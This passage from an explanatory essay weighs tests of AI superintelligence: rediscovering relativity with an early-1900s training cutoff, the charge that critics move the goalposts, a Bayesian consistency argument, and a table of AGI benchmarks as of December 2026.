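New concepts are even harder to judge. The New Indian Express quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that success in mathematics depends on whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly". A correct proof that hardly anyone can follow does badly by this standard at first, but once people understand it, they may use something from it for a century. A chapter of Patel's *Grant Sanderson* covers how long it can take to verify a conceptual breakthrough, and gives a figure of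 up to a hundred years. Some of the ideas in the Riemann proof could therefore be important new concepts, but neither side can yet show whether they are.

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model given only what people knew in the early 1900s could discover relativity. We already know how valuable relativity is, so the test avoids the long wait to judge a new discovery. The answer also can't be in the model's training data.

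The choice of cutoff date makes a great difference. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, when Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics, and he completed general relativity in 1915. A model with a cutoff of 1911 would therefore start with special relativity and some of Einstein's early ideas about gravity. It could also check a new theory of gravity against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for that difference.

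The experiment is difficult to do properly. People had written far less by 1911 than they have now, and much of it has never been digitised, so a model trained only on that text would probably be much weaker than a frontier model. Later knowledge could get into the training data through modern introductions to old books or through misdated texts. The prompt could also reveal the main idea, for example by asking whether gravity might be a property of space and time.

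Nobody seems to have made a convincing attempt with a model near the frontier. The Singularity Gate benchmark tested a modern version of the question, but the paper reporting its low scores has serious flaws, and the models could not test their ideas. If a proper attempt failed, that would count against superintelligence, provided the training data were good enough for the attempt to be fair. It would not show that the model was less capable than a typical physicist, because typical physicists did not find general relativity either.

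### Do critics keep raising the bar?

Defenders of the models often complain that critics choose a new test whenever a machine passes the old one. One user who replied to LeCun said he sounded like the people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The complaint has some merit: Scientific American acknowledges that people keep changing their definitions of AGI as machines learn new skills.

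The Turing test is the oldest example. Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and researchers have claimed for years that AI systems can. Seth now calls it "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". His criticism would have carried more weight before machines passed the test, but he has a good reason for it, since the test depends on what people find convincing, and that changes as they get used to chatbots.

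Some people gave their warnings in advance. Three years before their 2026 interview, Patel asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark. Models later reached that level, and there was still plenty of human work they could not do. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* shows that LeCun was already using self-driving as a test in April 2024, so he can't have chosen it to avoid admitting defeat over a theorem that came two and a half years later.

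People usually adopt a test because humans who pass it can also do many other things. If a machine passes but can't do those things, the test measured less than people thought, and it makes sense to look for a better one. Changing the test is unfair only if a critic said that passing would settle the matter and then refused to accept the result.

Critics who drop a test for this reason should also reconsider what they concluded from earlier failures. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, described an Apple study in which models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. Claude solved it less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Seven discs take at least 2⁷ − 1 = 127 moves and eight take 255. If the model had made random slips at a constant rate, 80% at seven discs would have become about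 64% at eight, so something else must have gone wrong. The result showed a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure, but it was not decisive evidence against language models, which were settling famous open problems within about a year.

Probability theory makes the same demand on both sides. If S is "the system is superintelligent", then

P(S) = P(S | pass) · P(pass) + P(S | fail) · P(fail).

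A person's current probability for S must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose someone gives S a probability of 20%, thinks a pass and a failure equally likely, and would drop to 5% after a failure. They must then rise to 35% after a pass. A critic who treats a failure as strong evidence against S therefore can't treat a pass as meaningless. By the same rule, an enthusiast who treats 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as strong evidence for S should have treated the scores below 1% in March as strong evidence against it.

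Shane Legg's forecast is a good example of a measured response. According to Inc. Russia, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, amid the run of new scientific results. If those results were his only reason, he considered them a little under twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't.

Good's 1965 definition was already as strict as anything LeCun or Marcus asks for. Most of the changes since then have been in the tests people use as substitutes for it. The table shows the state of those tests in early December 2026.

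| Test | Latest result | Mark | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in conversation | Researchers have reported passes for years | Passed | Depends on how easily people are convinced |
| School competition mathematics (AIME) | o3 aced it in December 2024 | Passed | Easy to check, and a poor guide to other abilities |
| Driving in all conditions | No level-5 car exists | Failed | Not clearly intellectual work, and other systems drive the cars |
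| A child's physical skill | Robots fall well short, according to LeCun | Failed | Not clearly intellectual work |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten expert tasks | No full comparison with the best experts | Unmeasured | Judges may not agree on what counts as success |
| Lasting learning, model alone | Internal numbers normally stay fixed after training | Failed | Few people use a model without a harness |
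| Lasting learning, with notes | No fair comparison with new employees | Unmeasured | Notes may hold facts better than skills |
| Unfamiliar environments (ARC-AGI-3) | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness | Disputed | Small games with fixed rules |
| Reliability on long tasks | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Unmeasured for the newest models | Mostly technical tasks, and too few long ones |
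| Abstraction and prediction (SuperARC) | The models of early 2025 did badly | Unmeasured for current models | No comparison with people |
| Posing new questions | One theorem on a question that nobody had set | Disputed | The question was already well known |
| Creating new concepts | Possible candidates in the Riemann proof | Disputed | Their value may take decades to judge |
| Finding relativity with an early-1900s cutoff | No convincing attempt | Unmeasured | Too little text from the period to train a strong model |
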